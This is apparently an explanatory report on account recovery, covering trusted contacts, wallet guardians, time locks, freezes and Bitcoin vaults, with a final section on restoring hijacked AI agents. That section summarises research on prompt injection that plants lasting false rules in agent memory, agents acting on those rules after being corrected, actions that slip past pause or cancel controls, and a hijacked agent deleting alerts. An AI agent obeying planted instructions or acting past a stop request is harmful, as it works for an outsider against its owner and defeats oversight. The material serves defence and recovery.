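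Neither company's contacts can see what is in the account, and Google's contacts don't receive the owner's security alerts. This protects the owner's privacy, but a contact won't hear about a suspicious recovery attempt unless someone asks them for help. The 2009 system notified the other trustees as soon as one of them got a code.

Blessing and colleagues think trusted contacts are worth reconsidering as a way to recover encrypted data, which the provider can't restore. Calling a friend would be too much trouble for a daily login, but not for recovering years of photographs.

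### Why a new contact has to wait

When a Google user invites someone to be a recovery contact, that person has seven days to accept. The user can't use the contact for recovery until another seven days have passed. This second delay stops a hijacker from adding an accomplice as a way back into the account.

Suppose a hijacker gets in on Monday and invites an accomplice to be a recovery contact, and the accomplice accepts the same day. On Wednesday, the owner changes the password and signs the hijacker out. If the new contact counted immediately, the accomplice could help the hijacker back in that evening. Under Google's rule, the accomplice can't help until the following Monday, which gives the owner five days to find and remove the unfamiliar contact.

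The delay on new recovery contacts helps only if the owner checks the contact list. If a hijacker adds a contact and then quietly reads the victim's email for a week, Google will treat that contact like any other.

The delay doesn't inconvenience honest owners who add their contacts well before they need them. An owner who has just lost a phone but is still signed in on a laptop can add a sister as a contact that evening, but the sister can't help for another week, so the owner has to keep the laptop working until then.

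### Wallets with no company to overrule the rules

Whoever holds the private key to an ordinary cryptocurrency wallet controls the money in it, and nobody can reset a lost key. A smart-contract wallet puts the money under the control of a program on a blockchain, which can accept a new key if enough guardians approve it. No support agent can waive that requirement, whether for an impostor or for an honest owner.

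Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the Ethereum blockchain, argued for this kind of social recovery in a 2021 essay. The owner of an ordinary wallet can lose everything through one mistake, such as mislaying the key or letting someone copy the written backup. A multisig wallet avoids this by requiring signatures from several keys, but the owner must collect them for every payment. With social recovery, the owner spends with a single key and needs the guardians only after losing it.

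In a 2023 Reddit post, *Ethereum Social Custody*, Buterin was more cautious about how much money to protect with social recovery. He recommended it for small balances, once such wallets had matured, and multisig for savings. He kept most of his own funds in a multisig wallet.

In February 2025, Vitalik Buterin said that many people had lost huge amounts of cryptocurrency through "*loss* rather than theft" (CryptoSlate's *Ethereum’s Vitalik Buterin calls for wallet security focus*). A wallet that only makes theft harder, for example by adding another secret to remember, can make such losses more common.

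### Argent's guardians, time lock and wallet lock

On Ethereum, the smart-contract wallet Argent lets owners choose friends, spare devices or hardware wallets as guardians. Every new wallet starts with a guardian run by the company, which checks the owner's email and phone. According to Argent's *How to add a guardian*, adding one takes 36 hours and nobody can skip the delay. Without the delay, a thief with the owner's key could add enough of his own guardians to outvote the real ones before anyone noticed.

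An owner who loses the key sets up a new one, which at least half of the guardians must approve. The contract then starts a 36-hour time lock, during which nobody can spend from the wallet. Argent told the security company OpenZeppelin in 2020 that it also alerted the owner by text message and email. If nobody cancels the recovery, the new key replaces the old one when the time lock ends.

Cancelling takes a majority of a group made up of the owner and all the guardians. Argent sets these thresholds:

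| Guardians | Needed to approve a new key | Needed to cancel |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 guardian | The owner or the guardian |
| 2 | 1 guardian | 2 of the 3 people |
| 3 | 2 guardians | 2 of the 4 people |
| 4 | 2 guardians | 3 of the 5 people |
| 5 | 3 guardians | 3 of the 6 people |

The current key can cancel a recovery by itself only if the wallet has a single guardian. With more guardians, canceling also requires help from at least one of them. This prevents a thief who has stolen the key from blocking the owner's recovery alone, but it also prevents the owner from stopping a false recovery alone. With two guardians, one dishonest guardian can start a takeover, and the owner has 36 hours to reach the other and cancel it.

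During the time lock on a new key, a thief who has the old key can still spend the money. To prevent this, Argent lets any one guardian lock the wallet for five days. A locked wallet can't send money, but the owner can still recover the wallet.

In a hypothetical case, a thief steals Noor's phone on Friday evening and knows her PIN. Her brother, one of her five guardians, locks the wallet at seven. By noon on Saturday, he and two friends have approved the key on her new phone. The key takes effect at midnight on Sunday, before the five-day lock would have expired on Wednesday. The thief could cancel the recovery only with the support of two guardians. But any guardian can also unlock the wallet, so a single guardian helping the thief could undo the brother's lock on Friday night, before the recovery had started.

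OpenZeppelin's *Argent vulnerability report* (2020) described a flaw in wallets with no guardians. Recovery required approval from half of a wallet's guardians, so a stranger could start recovering a wallet that had none without anyone's approval. OpenZeppelin found 329 wallets at immediate risk, 74 of which held money. The owner could cancel the recovery, but the attacker could keep the wallet locked by immediately starting another each time.

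Argent began contacting the owners a day after OpenZeppelin reported the flaw, and fixed it within a week. But three days after the report, only 13 of the 329 wallets had a new guardian. Even if all 13 were among the 74 that held money, just 18% of those owners had protected themselves. A 36-hour time lock leaves little time for owners who react this slowly.

Argent has since moved its Ethereum wallet to a separate app and no longer accepts new accounts there. It sends new customers to its main wallet, now called Ready, which runs on Starknet, a network built on top of Ethereum. The Ready mobile app still uses guardians, according to *Ready Wallet*, an ethereum.org listing last reviewed in September 2025. The time limits differ on Starknet. *Argent Account & Multisig for StarkNet* (2023), a security audit by Consensys Diligence, warned owners that they had a week to react if a compromised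 guardian tried to remove them.

Argent has also offered a recovery method that doesn't require guardians to vote. According to Argent's *Off-chain recovery*, the owner keeps an encrypted copy of the wallet's key on iCloud or Google Drive, and Argent holds the code that decrypts it. Argent releases the code after a two-factor check and a 48-hour cancellation window. An impostor would also need to get into the cloud account, so the wallet's safety depends partly on how Apple or Google handles account recovery.

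### How many guardians should have to agree

Requiring more guardians to approve a recovery makes abuse harder but increases the chance that the owner can't reach enough of them. Suppose an owner has five guardians. Each has a 10% chance of being unreachable when the owner needs help and a 5% chance of being corruptible, meaning that an attacker could bribe or fool them. These rates are invented, and for now we assume that each guardian's behaviour is independent of the others'.

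Suppose three of five guardians must agree to a recovery, and each independently has a 10% chance of being unreachable. Recovery fails when at least three are unreachable. The chance that exactly three are is 10 × 0.1³ × 0.9², or 0.81%, where 10 is the number of ways to pick three people out of five. Adding the chances for four and five gives 0.86%. If an attacker has a 5% chance of winning over each guardian, the same calculation gives a 0.12% chance of winning over at least three.

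| Guardians who must agree | Recovery fails | Guardians can take over |
|---|---|---|
| 1 of 5 | 0.001% | 23% |
| 2 of 5 | 0.05% | 2.3% |
| 3 of 5 | 0.86% | 0.12% |
| 4 of 5 | 8.1% | 0.003% |
| 5 of 5 | 41% | 0.00003% |

Requiring two guardians instead of three cuts failed recoveries by about 0.8 percentage points but raises the risk of abuse by about 2.1 points. The added risk matters more than those figures suggest, because dishonest guardians threaten every owner, while a failed recovery hurts only owners who have lost their key. If one owner in 20 ever loses the key, requiring three guardians leaves about 0.04% of all owners locked out and 0.12% open to a takeover. Requiring two leaves almost nobody locked out but 2.3% open to a takeover.

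Requiring four approvals would be better still if fewer than about 1.5% of owners ever needed recovery, assuming that a lost wallet costs as much as a stolen one. Most people who keep a wallet for years are probably more likely than that to lose the key, so three is a sensible choice.

In the example, guardians are either reachable or not, but a reachable guardian may have lost their own key. A friend who agreed to help in 2023, for instance, may still be willing to sign but unable to because they replaced the phone that held their key. Buterin advises owners to test each guardian at least once a year.

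### Why friends and relatives are not independent

People usually choose guardians from a few circles, such as family, old friends and colleagues. Members of a circle tend to hear the same stories and often take the same side in a quarrel. In a divorce, an owner might lose the support of a spouse, two in-laws and a mutual friend in the same month. Relatives may also be unreachable at the same time because they are on the same flight or affected by the same power cut.

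Small shared risks can matter more than individual ones. Suppose there is a 1% chance of an event that makes all five guardians corruptible, and each guardian's separate risk is lowered to keep their total risk at 5%. The chance that at least three will go along with a takeover rises from 0.12% to about 1.1%. Requiring four hardly helps, because the shared event alone keeps the chance at 1%. An owner would gain more by replacing one of the in-laws with a former colleague in another country.

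Guardians that are companies or devices can also share a weakness. In June 2024, attackers broke into a server at Loopring, which makes an Ethereum wallet and ran a default guardian for its customers. According to Loopring's *Postmortem Incident Report and Path Forward* (2024), the attackers replaced customers' contact details with their own email addresses and requested recovery. The system sent them the verification codes, and Loopring's guardian then approved the new keys. The attackers emptied 58 of more than 40,000 wallets. Qureshi put the loss at $5 million in *Loopring's ‘Most Secure’ Smart Wallet Breached For $5 Million*.

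Most of the victims had no other guardian. Three or four (Loopring gives both numbers) had added a second, but it was another Loopring wallet whose only guardian was the company's. A single break-in therefore defeated both guardians, even though they appeared independent.

Loopring now has staff review every recovery request, and it advises customers to have at least three guardians. Reviewers might have noticed a sudden run of requests with new email addresses. Staff review also gives a company some of the control that social recovery was supposed to remove.

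Buterin suggests choosing guardians who don't know one another, live in different cities or countries, and use different wallets and operating systems. He would let the owner control some of the guardians, but few enough that the others could recover the money if the owner disappeared. If recovery requires three of five guardians, the owner could control at most two. He also tells guardians to ask a question only the owner could answer, such as what the two of them ate when they last met, because AI can now imitate a voice or face on a call.

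The 2009 experiment exposed a drawback of keeping guardians from knowing about one another. If owners forget whom they chose, no trustee can name the rest, so Schechter and colleagues suggested telling trustees about one another. A sealed list kept with a will or in a safe deposit box would remind the owner without revealing the guardians to each other. On a public blockchain, a recovery may also reveal the guardians' addresses to anyone watching. Some newer designs let guardians prove that they belong to the approved group without publishing its membership.

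### What the time lock adds when guardians collude

Three dishonest guardians out of five could replace the owner's key and empty the wallet within minutes unless a time lock delays the key change. During that delay, an owner who still has the old key may be able to stop them.

Whether a takeover succeeds depends on who can cancel the recovery. Candide's *Account Recovery*, published in 2026, documents a recovery module that developers can add to their wallets. The module lets the owner cancel unauthorised attempts. If the owner can cancel alone and notices at a rate of 0.5 a day, as in the earlier cost model, five independent guardians have the following chances of a successful takeover.

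| Time lock | Three must agree | Two must agree |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.12% | 2.3% |
| 36 hours | 0.05% | 1.1% |
| 3 days | 0.03% | 0.5% |
| 14 days | 0.0001% | 0.002% |

A long time lock could therefore make it safe to require only two guardians, which almost eliminates failed recoveries. But the owner would have to wait two weeks for the money, and the lock only helps if the owner notices the takeover attempt. If owners notice at the rate of 0.12 a day suggested by the experiment with login warnings, 19% of takeovers would survive even a 14-day wait, and the chance of a successful takeover with two guardians would be about 0.4%.

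Wallet makers haven't agreed on a standard waiting period. IPTF, an Ethereum group that publishes design patterns for institutions, lists time locks ranging from 36 hours for Argent to 14 days for Candide. Candide's *SocialRecoveryModule SDK Reference* gives a default of three days, but developers can choose another period, so owners should check the setting in their own wallet.

Under Argent's rules, an owner with five guardians, three of them dishonest, needs both honest guardians to help cancel a fraudulent recovery. If each is reachable 90% of the time, the owner can cancel at most 81% of the time. If four guardians are dishonest, the owner can't cancel at all. Three dishonest guardians can also cancel an honest recovery, because cancelling takes half of the six people, counting the owner. An owner who has lost the key would then depend on those guardians to regain access.

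Colluding guardians do best to wait until the owner loses the key, because the owner can then no longer cancel their recovery request. The security company Zellic considers this case in *Guardians could prevent account recovery*, an audit note on another wallet. If guardians can replace a pending request, honest and colluding groups can keep replacing each other's requests, as long as each group has enough members. If they can't, the first valid request stands, so the honest guardians must act before the colluders do. Zellic found no strong reason to prefer either rule.

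An owner who still has the key can cancel a false recovery request and remove the guardians who made it. Dishonest guardians therefore have a reason to leave the wallet alone until the owner tells them that the phone holding the key is gone.

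## Freezing quickly and handing over slowly

Any one guardian can lock an Argent wallet immediately, but giving it a new key takes at least half of the guardians and a 36-hour wait. On WhatsApp, an owner can sign out a hijacker immediately by entering a code sent to their number, but must wait seven days to get in without the PIN. In most disputes over accounts, a provider should likewise need little evidence to freeze an account, but much more evidence and a waiting period to give someone control of it.

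### Why a freeze needs less evidence

The argument for freezing an account quickly but handing it over slowly is that a mistaken freeze is easier to undo than a mistaken handover. A provider can lift a freeze, but returning an account to its owner doesn't make private messages private again or bring back money the impostor has sent.

Some kinds of damage are harder to reverse than others. *Phoenix* (2021), a paper on protecting cryptocurrency, points out that a card company or a court can reverse a fraudulent payment, but reversing one on a blockchain requires a large share of users to change the currency's rules. That had happened only once in Ethereum's history.

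The cost model shows how far apart the two standards of evidence can be. A takeover costs 5,000 dollars, and each day without the account costs the owner 20. A three-day freeze after someone reports an intruder costs the owner 60 dollars if the report is false and saves 5,000 if it is true, so the freeze is worthwhile if the report has more than about a 1.2% chance of being true.

Now suppose the account is frozen, and ten more days of checks would settle who owns it but cost the owner 200 dollars. Handing it over immediately saves the 200 dollars but risks losing 5,000, so it makes sense only if the provider is more than 96% sure that the claimant is the owner. If backups and payment reversals cut the cost of a mistaken handover to 300 dollars, the provider would need to be only about 33% sure.

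A freeze can also do permanent harm. If a builder would lose a 2,000-dollar contract because of three days without email, a freeze is justified only when the report is at least 29% likely to be true.

### Bitcoin vaults

*Bitcoin Covenants* (Möser, Eyal and Sirer, 2016) applies the principle to money with a "vault". The owner has a vault key for withdrawals and a recovery key, preferably kept offline. The vault key can start a withdrawal, but the coins are then held for a set time, such as 100 blocks (about 17 hours), in public view on the blockchain. If a thief started the withdrawal, the owner can use the recovery key to redirect the coins at any time during the delay. The redirected coins must wait another 100 blocks before anyone can spend them.

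Neither key can therefore withdraw money quickly. The recovery key works immediately, but it can only stop a withdrawal and restart the waiting period. Hacking Distributed's *How to Implement Secure Bitcoin Vaults* (2016) compares this to reporting a stolen card to the bank, and argues that thieves who expect to be stopped are less likely to attack. That is plausible for a thief who knows about the vault, but software that steals every key it finds would probably attack anyway.

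The owner pays for this protection with a delay on every honest withdrawal, so a vault suits savings better than daily spending.

The design needs covenants, which are rules about where coins can go next, and Bitcoin still doesn't support them directly. According to Wang's *A Comparison of Bitcoin Covenant Proposals for Vaults*, the most practical substitute is to sign the permitted transactions in advance and then delete the signing key, so that nobody can sign different ones. This fixes the amount from the start. The network can't check that the owner deleted the key, and an owner who loses the signed withdrawal loses the coins.

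Several proposed additions to Bitcoin would remove the need to delete keys. OP_CHECKCONTRACTVERIFY, which has replaced an earlier proposal called OP_VAULT, would let owners withdraw some of their coins and name the destination when the withdrawal starts. A monitoring service could then raise an alarm if the destination wasn't on the owner's list. In designs that don't require the destination to be named at the start, a thief's withdrawal looks the same as the owner's until the coins leave.

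### Claims backed by a deposit

A vault helps only people who set one up in advance. *Reactive Key-Loss Protection in Blockchains* (Blackshear, Chalkias and colleagues, 2021) describes a procedure for owners who have lost their only key and made no preparations. It relies on the fact that the owner is usually the first to know the key is gone. Anyone can claim an account, but an owner who still has the key can use it to defeat the claim.

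1. The claimant pays a deposit and records the claim in a scrambled form that hides which account it concerns. Otherwise, someone could copy the claim and file it first.
2. Within a few hours or days, the claimant reveals the account and pays a second deposit. Both deposits go into the claimed account.
3. For the next few months, or even years, the owner can cancel the claim by signing with the key. On some blockchains, any ordinary payment from the account could count.
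4. If nobody cancels, the claimant gets the account and the deposits in it.

An honest claimant gets the deposits back, while a false claimant forfeits them to the owner. Blackshear and colleagues suggest, as examples, a first deposit of 100 dollars where the average account holds 1,000, and a second of 10% of the claimed account's balance. For an account holding 50,000 dollars, the deposits total 5,100. A false claim would then be profitable on average only if the owner had more than a 9% chance of failing to respond. If the wait is six months and the owner has a constant daily chance of noticing the claim, the risk exceeds 9% when the owner would take more than about 11 weeks on average to notice.

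Speculators could file hidden claims against many dormant accounts and reveal one when the real owner files, because the earlier claim takes precedence. To discourage this, owners can occasionally file fake claims against their own accounts. If a speculator reveals his claim in response, the owner cancels that claim and the speculator loses his deposits.

An attacker might also destroy the owner's key and then claim the account. Blackshear and colleagues therefore propose a "dead man's key", which can cancel claims but can't spend money, so the owner can give copies to relatives without risking theft. But a hostile relative could use a copy to cancel the owner's own claim, leaving the deposits in an account the owner can't open.

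A claim doesn't freeze the account, so a false one does almost no harm to an attentive owner. *Protecting Quantum Procrastinators with Signature Lifting* (2023) uses similar reasoning to support a one-year challenge period in a scheme to protect Bitcoin from quantum computers. The owner can defeat a false claim by spending the coins normally, so at worst the owner has to spend them earlier than planned.

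The procedure can't help an owner whose key has been copied, because the thief can already spend the money. It also excludes people who can't afford the deposits. Someone who has just lost access to their savings may not have 5,100 dollars to lock up for six months.

### Which lost and stolen credentials a rule can survive

Mouallem and Eyal analyse what a provider can achieve if it can't count on an objection arriving in time. A credential is safe if only the owner has it, lost if nobody has it, leaked if the owner and the attacker both have it, and stolen if only the attacker has it. A rule reliably identifies the owner only when the owner has enough credentials to satisfy it and the attacker doesn't. For an account with a phone and a password, this gives the following results.

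| State of the credentials | Both required | Either accepted | Only the phone accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both safe | Works | Works | Works |
| One safe, one lost | Fails | Works | Works if the phone is safe |
| One safe, one leaked | Works | Fails | Works if the phone is safe |
| One safe, one stolen | Fails | Fails | Works if the phone is safe |
| Neither safe | Fails | Fails | Fails |

No rule can work in the last row, because the attacker has everything the owner has. Mouallem and Eyal prove that no single rule is best across all the other cases. With any number of credentials, changing a sensible rule to handle a new situation makes it fail in another.

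The best choice therefore depends on which faults are likely. If two credentials each have a 10% chance of being lost and never leak, accepting either one raises the success rate from 90% to 99%. But if one has a 10% chance of being lost and the other a 10% chance of leaking, no rule does better than 90%. A third credential helps, since a rule that accepts any two of three still works if any one of them is lost, leaked or stolen.

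A provider that can wait for both sides to respond has better options. *Interactive Multi-Credential Authentication* (Maram, Kelkar and Eyal, 2024) studies systems in which messages arrive within a known time and the user has a period to abort. For example, if the credentials were a password and a phone, a provider could wait, favour whoever presented more credentials, and settle a tie in favour of whoever had the phone. If the owner always responded in time, this rule would work whenever at least one credential was safe, unless the phone was stolen and the password was safe.

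Maram and colleagues also recommend ranking credentials and using "sticky" security notifications. These are presumably alerts that an intruder can't easily remove, unlike the reset email that Mat Honan's hackers put in the trash.

### Freezes as a weapon

The main objection to quick freezes is that a malicious person can request one too. *CompChall* (Goyal, Kumar and colleagues, 2011) describes how people competing in Yahoo! auctions locked rivals out by deliberately entering wrong passwords. Unlocking accounts automatically after 12 hours wouldn't solve the problem, because a program could lock them again every 12 hours.

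A safeguard against malicious freezes may stop one kind of attacker but do little against others. A rival may need only one freeze at the right moment, while an extortionist needs the victim to fear repeated freezes. An abusive partner may have no financial motive and may know every personal detail the provider asks about.

**Limits on repetition.** Suppose one in ten first reports about an account is true, but only one in 200 sixth reports is true when the previous five were false. With the 1.2% threshold, the provider should act on the first report but not on the sixth, unless it includes new evidence. A cap of one three-day freeze every 30 days would limit the time lost to freezes to 10%, but a thief could use up the allowance with a false report and attack as soon as the freeze ended. The cap should therefore apply only to reports with weak evidence, so that the owner can still request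 a freeze from a device they have used for years.

A platform could require a 60-dollar deposit from anyone who reports an account to have it frozen, and give the money to the owner if the report was false. An ordinary owner would then be no worse off after a three-day freeze, and an extortionist's threat would be much weaker. But a rival who expected to gain 500 dollars by freezing a bakery's account over a busy weekend would still pay. Deposits also exclude people whose wallet was stolen with their phone, or whose partner controls the household money. On a blockchain, a signature can defeat a claim automatically, but an ordinary platform would have to judge whether a report was false, and might pay the deposit to a thief.

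Having a freeze expire automatically limits the harm from a single mistake, but not from repeated reports. It can also let a thief back in before the provider has finished investigating. The provider could extend the freeze if it received new evidence, but a repeat of the original report would not count.

A provider can partially freeze an account by blocking outgoing payments, deletions and changes to login details while leaving reading and incoming payments open. The bakery could still see its orders and get paid, so a rival would gain less from a false report. Incoming payments are fairly safe if the money has to stay in the account. Reading is riskier, because an intruder in someone's main inbox can collect password-reset links for other services. The provider could hide new reset links and allow reading only on devices that had access long before the dispute, though an abusive partner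 might still read messages on an old family computer.

Partial freezes look like the best general safeguard against false reports because they reduce the harm whatever the reporter's motive. Providers still need to limit repeated freezes, since even a partial freeze can ruin a business if it is renewed indefinitely.

### When both sides can keep cancelling

If a thief steals both keys to a Bitcoin vault, the thief and the owner can each keep redirecting the coins. The owner needs to respond only once per delay period, so Möser and colleagues say that with a long delay it takes little to keep blocking the thief. But whoever misses a turn first loses. If the owner misses 1% of turns and the thief misses 5%, the thief gets the coins about 17% of the time. If both sides use software that never misses, nobody gets them. The thief might then offer to stop in return for a share, although contacting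 the owner would give investigators a lead.

The vaults that Wang compares avoid this loop by sending redirected coins only to an address the owner chose in advance. A thief who can trigger recovery can interrupt withdrawals but can't send the coins to himself. If he also steals the key to the chosen address, he can still take all the coins.

An online platform can examine evidence that a blockchain can't. When two sides keep cancelling each other's requests, the platform could freeze the account, stop accepting cancellations from either side and have someone review the dispute. The reviewer should give more weight to credentials that long predate the dispute, such as a phone number added six years ago rather than last week. This works against a hijacker who has just replaced the owner's details, but not against the burglar with Ines's old iPad. To rule out the burglar, the reviewer would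 need evidence that couldn't have been stolen with the iPad, such as an in-person identity check.

The review also needs a deadline, because the freeze costs the real owner 20 dollars a day, whichever side they are on. If the reviewer is 90% sure of one side, handing the account to that side has an expected cost of 500 dollars (10% of 5,000), so more than 25 days of further checks would cost more than they could save. At 99%, the limit is two and a half days.

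The platform can then return control in stages. It might restore reading and ordinary messaging first, and keep blocking large payments, deletions and changes to login details for another month. If the other claimant offers better evidence during that month, the platform can still reverse much of the handover.

If the evidence remains evenly balanced, the platform needs a default that doesn't reward stalling. Leaving the account with its current user would help a thief who has taken it over, and giving it to the claimant would help an impostor. A better default is to restore the login details from, say, 90 days before the dispute and alert both sides. This fails if the thief got in earlier or the owner has lost all the old credentials. The platform may then have to keep the account frozen, even though that also locks out the real owner.

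## Returning a hijacked AI agent to its owner's control

The owner of a hijacked email account can usually regain control by setting a new password and signing out every other device. Regaining control of a hijacked AI agent also requires repairing the agent, even though the owner may have had every password throughout. The agent acts for an outsider because of a false instruction in its memory, a changed setting, an added tool, a scheduled task or a stolen credential, and most of these survive a password change.

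### What a new password leaves in place

OpenClaw, a personal agent that runs on its owner's computer, stores much of what guides its behaviour in ordinary files. *Your Agent, Their Asset* (2026) divides these into skills, which can include programs that run directly on the computer; identity files, which describe the owner and how the agent should behave; and a memory file of facts and preferences. According to *ZoneClaw* (2026), OpenClaw reloads its memory and instruction files at startup, so a single change to them can affect later sessions.

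*Understanding and Evaluating Claw-like Agent Security Through a Computer-Systems Lens* (2026) points out that agents of this kind don't check whether anyone has tampered with the files. If a malicious tool adds a section to the memory file, the agent treats that section as its own note in the next conversation.

| What the outsider left behind | Effect of a new password | What removes it |
|---|---|---|
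| A false rule in memory | None | Deleting the rule and every copy or summary of it |
| A changed settings file | None | Restoring an earlier version |
| An added tool | None | Removing the tool and undoing its changes |
| A scheduled task or queued order | Usually none | Cancelling it at the service that holds it |
| A stolen access token (a credential that lets software act without the password) | Depends on the service | Revoking the token |

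Correcting the agent in conversation doesn't remove a stored rule either. *From Storage to Steering* (2026) describes how an agent can accept the correction but keep the rule in memory, then follow it again in a later task.

### How long planted instructions last

Attackers often plant these rules through prompt injection, which means putting them in text the agent reads. *MemSecBench* (Chen, Xie and colleagues, 2026) measured what happens next in 310 invented cases from programming, home life and office work. They ran each case on 24 combinations of agent software (OpenClaw or a similar agent called Hermes), memory system and language model. The agent first encountered the attacker's content during an ordinary task, and later got an innocent task on a related subject.

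The malicious content stayed in memory in 84.2% of cases. The agents recalled it during the later task in 76.1% and acted on it in 53.7%, and the full attack succeeded in 50.3%. These rates cover only cases where the content had already reached the agent, so they don't measure how often real attackers succeed.

In one example from the research, a supplier's PDF gives a payment procedure that expires on 30 June. If the agent saves the procedure without the date, it may send a payment to the wrong account in July.

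Ordinary use doesn't reliably remove planted memories. *MemPoison* (2026) found in tests that they still worked after 10 to 40 rounds of harmless conversation, even as the memory system merged, updated and discarded entries.

There is less evidence from deployed agents. OWASP (2025), a software security organisation, cites an attack on the memory of Google's Gemini whose effects appeared long after the first interaction. Nobody appears to have published an account that follows a live OpenClaw compromise through to recovery, so most of the evidence below comes from laboratory tests.

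### The order of restoration

An owner or provider can restore a hijacked agent in seven steps.

1. Stop the agent and revoke its access tokens. Block its outgoing connections and hold its queued tasks.
2. Copy the logs, memory, settings and list of scheduled tasks before changing anything.
3. Find the last state from before the attacker's first change.
4. Rebuild the agent from that state, with a fresh installation and tools from their original publishers.
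5. Issue new credentials and cancel any old ones that still work.
6. Review what the agent did and what it was about to do.
7. Return its permissions in stages, starting with those that can do the least harm.

The first two steps follow the containment advice in *SoK: The Attack Surface of Agentic AI* (2026). The rest of the order is an inference from research on memory and revocation, and nobody appears to have tested the whole sequence.

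Rebuilding the agent before copying its logs could destroy the evidence of when the attack began. If the owner issues new credentials before rebuilding, they go to an agent that may still follow the attacker's instructions. The owner has to replace the old credentials because the agent could have leaked them. OpenClaw, for example, stores credentials in plain text, according to *ASTELD* (2026).

*AIR* (2026), an incident-response system for agents, contains the harm, restores a safe state and ends the compromised task. It then adds a rule to prevent a repeat. But it relies on the agent to carry out the remedy, which is a poor choice when the attacker has changed the agent's memory.

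### Stopping the agent from outside

*Stop Means Stop* (Khan, 2026) tested the pause, cancel and timeout controls in six open-source frameworks for building agents. Five of them can pause for human approval before an action, but in all five, a second action from the same step could go ahead during the pause, so a rejection came too late to prevent it. Some cancelled tasks also took effect after the framework had reported them cancelled.

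With real language models running the frameworks, actions slipped through in 215 of 1,200 runs. On more realistic customer-service tasks, the models made changes one at a time and the problem didn't appear, but Khan could trigger it with injected text. Khan proposes a separate program that must approve every action before it takes effect. In the tests, it blocked every failure, provided the agent could not bypass it.

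Even with a separate control, stopping the agent may not stop the work it has started. *Authorization Revocation for Long-Running AI Agents* (Zhu and Wang, 2026) gives the example of an agent that has reserved something and left a job in another company's queue. After the owner's software receives a cancellation notice, revokes the token and confirms that the agent's process has ended, the queued job can still complete the reservation.

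Zhu and Wang propose that each outside service block further actions and account for those it had already accepted. If any service doesn't report back, the result is "indeterminate", however long the owner waits. In a small test without real providers, a late action got through in three runs where the receiving service had no block, and the service rejected it in two runs with the block.

Revoking a token can also take time. A service can check every token with its issuer, but this slows each transaction. Alternatively, the issuer can make tokens expire after about five minutes and refuse to renew a revoked one. *Crypto-bound identity-verified capability tokens for coordinating distributed AI agents* (2026) discusses both options. With five-minute tokens, an agent that places an order every 20 seconds could place 15 more after the owner revoked its token.

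The owner must also prove their identity through a channel the agent can't access. An email agent can read the codes and alerts that a provider sends to the owner's inbox. If the provider asked for confirmation by email, a hijacked agent could delete the message, as Mat Honan's attackers did with a message from Apple, or use the code to restart itself. The owner should be able to use a separate page to stop the agent and confirm the request with something the agent can't operate, such as a security key that must be touched.

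Apple's rule about device activity would also fail here. If a hijacked agent ran on the owner's laptop, its activity could look like the owner's and cancel the owner's recovery request.

### Finding a clean state

The agent's first harmful action does not reliably show when the attack began. *Agents of Chaos* (Truong-Le, Bennoui and colleagues, 2026), a review of 98 sources on attacks against agents, stresses that an attacker can insert harmful content long before it takes effect. If a provider keeps each nightly copy for 14 days and the attacker planted a rule 20 days ago, every remaining copy contains that rule.

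The owner needs records of where each of the agent's memories came from and what the agent later derived from it. *From Agent Traces to Trust* (2026) recommends keeping these links when the agent summarizes or paraphrases a memory. Without them, the owner might delete a false rule but miss a summary that repeats it. *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents* (2026) similarly notes that rollback repairs only the copies and descendants that someone has found.

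A rollback can also leave an agent with old files and newer records. In a test for *Safe to Resume?* (2026), the agent Hermes removed malicious code from a software project, checked the result and recorded that it was clean. The user then rolled the files back to a copy that still contained the malicious code, but the agent kept its record of the check, so it could release the malicious version as if it had passed. The owner can avoid this by restoring files, memory and task records from the same moment, or by discarding the records and repeating the checks.

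### What researchers have measured about repair

Much of the advice on protecting agents is untested. Truong-Le and colleagues found 660 cases in which a source matched a safeguard to an attack, but only 278 included a direct test. Those figures cover every kind of safeguard, including prevention. For repair, Chen and colleagues found no earlier study that fully checked whether an agent could lose a planted memory while keeping its genuine ones.

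Their own tests provide the most direct measurement. The researchers poisoned an agent's memory, then asked the agent in general terms to repair it, without identifying the false rule. The agents removed or neutralised the rule in 86.3% of cases, but in only 56.1% did they do so without losing any genuine memory they needed to keep. Success ranged from 21% to 93% across the 24 combinations, each run once per case.

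An owner rarely knows how many false rules an attacker has planted. If there were five, and the agent had an independent 86.3% chance of removing each, it would remove all five only 48% of the time.

Deleting a false entry from the store works well, but finding it is difficult. In a different study also called *MemPoison* (2026), deleting the known false entry restored normal behaviour in more than 90% of the tested cases.

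One way to recover a hijacked agent is to delete every memory that came from an untrusted source. *memorywire* (2026) compares seven repair procedures on 30 planted entries, using a score from 0 to 1 on which doing nothing and erasing everything both get 0. Removing entries by source scored highest, at 0.64, while a tool that looked for suspicious content scored 0.036. No automatic method could remove a false instruction embedded in an otherwise genuine memory without also losing the genuine part. The same team developed memorywire and the benchmark, so an independent test would be useful.

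*Forgetting is Not Always Bad* (Liu, Liang et al., 2026) describes a way to find abnormal memories. The system slightly alters the numerical code used to retrieve each memory, measures how well the memory withstands the change, and compares the result with the average. It then gradually reduces the weight of unusually fragile memories, so the agent retrieves them less often. The paper reports that this cut the success of one kind of attack, in which a trigger activates a planted memory, by more than 95%. The method assumes that only a small share of memories are bad. An attacker who planted many would shift the average and might make them look normal.

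Marking a memory as invalid is weaker than deleting it. Shen, Toyoda and Leung (2026), in *Revoked but Still Authoritative*, tested five memory systems with a company's outdated rules rather than an attacker's text. Two set-ups, one with its default filter switched off, still returned rules marked as revoked. Agents using these set-ups took the unsafe action in 43.1% of 1,620 trials. Telling the agents to disregard outdated rules reduced this only to 37.2%, because nothing showed them which rules were outdated. Filtering out the revoked rules before the agents read them reduced it to zero.

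These results favour restoring a copy from before the attack over asking the agent to clean its own memory. The owner loses genuine memories made since then, but can add the important ones back by hand.

### Official work on agent identity

Official guidance on revoking an agent's access is still at an early stage. NIST's *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (2026), a draft from the US standards agency, asks how organisations should issue, update and revoke agents' keys. The draft drew more than 600 formal responses, according to *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* (Galluzzo, 2026).

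The OpenID Foundation, which develops standards for online identity, described the open problems in managing agents' identities in *Identity Management for Agentic AI* (2025). In March 2026, it told NIST that there was a gap between what people expect of agent security and what developers have implemented (OpenID Foundation, 2026). OWASP's list of the ten main risks for agents includes memory poisoning, but an owner needs more than a list of risks to restore a compromised agent.

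### An email and purchasing agent, hour by hour

In this invented example, Tomas owns a furniture workshop. His agent reads suppliers' emails and orders materials with a company card. On Monday at 14:10, it reads an attachment containing a false instruction to prefer a new supplier and saves the instruction as one of Tomas's preferences. The provider copies the agent's state every night at 02:00.

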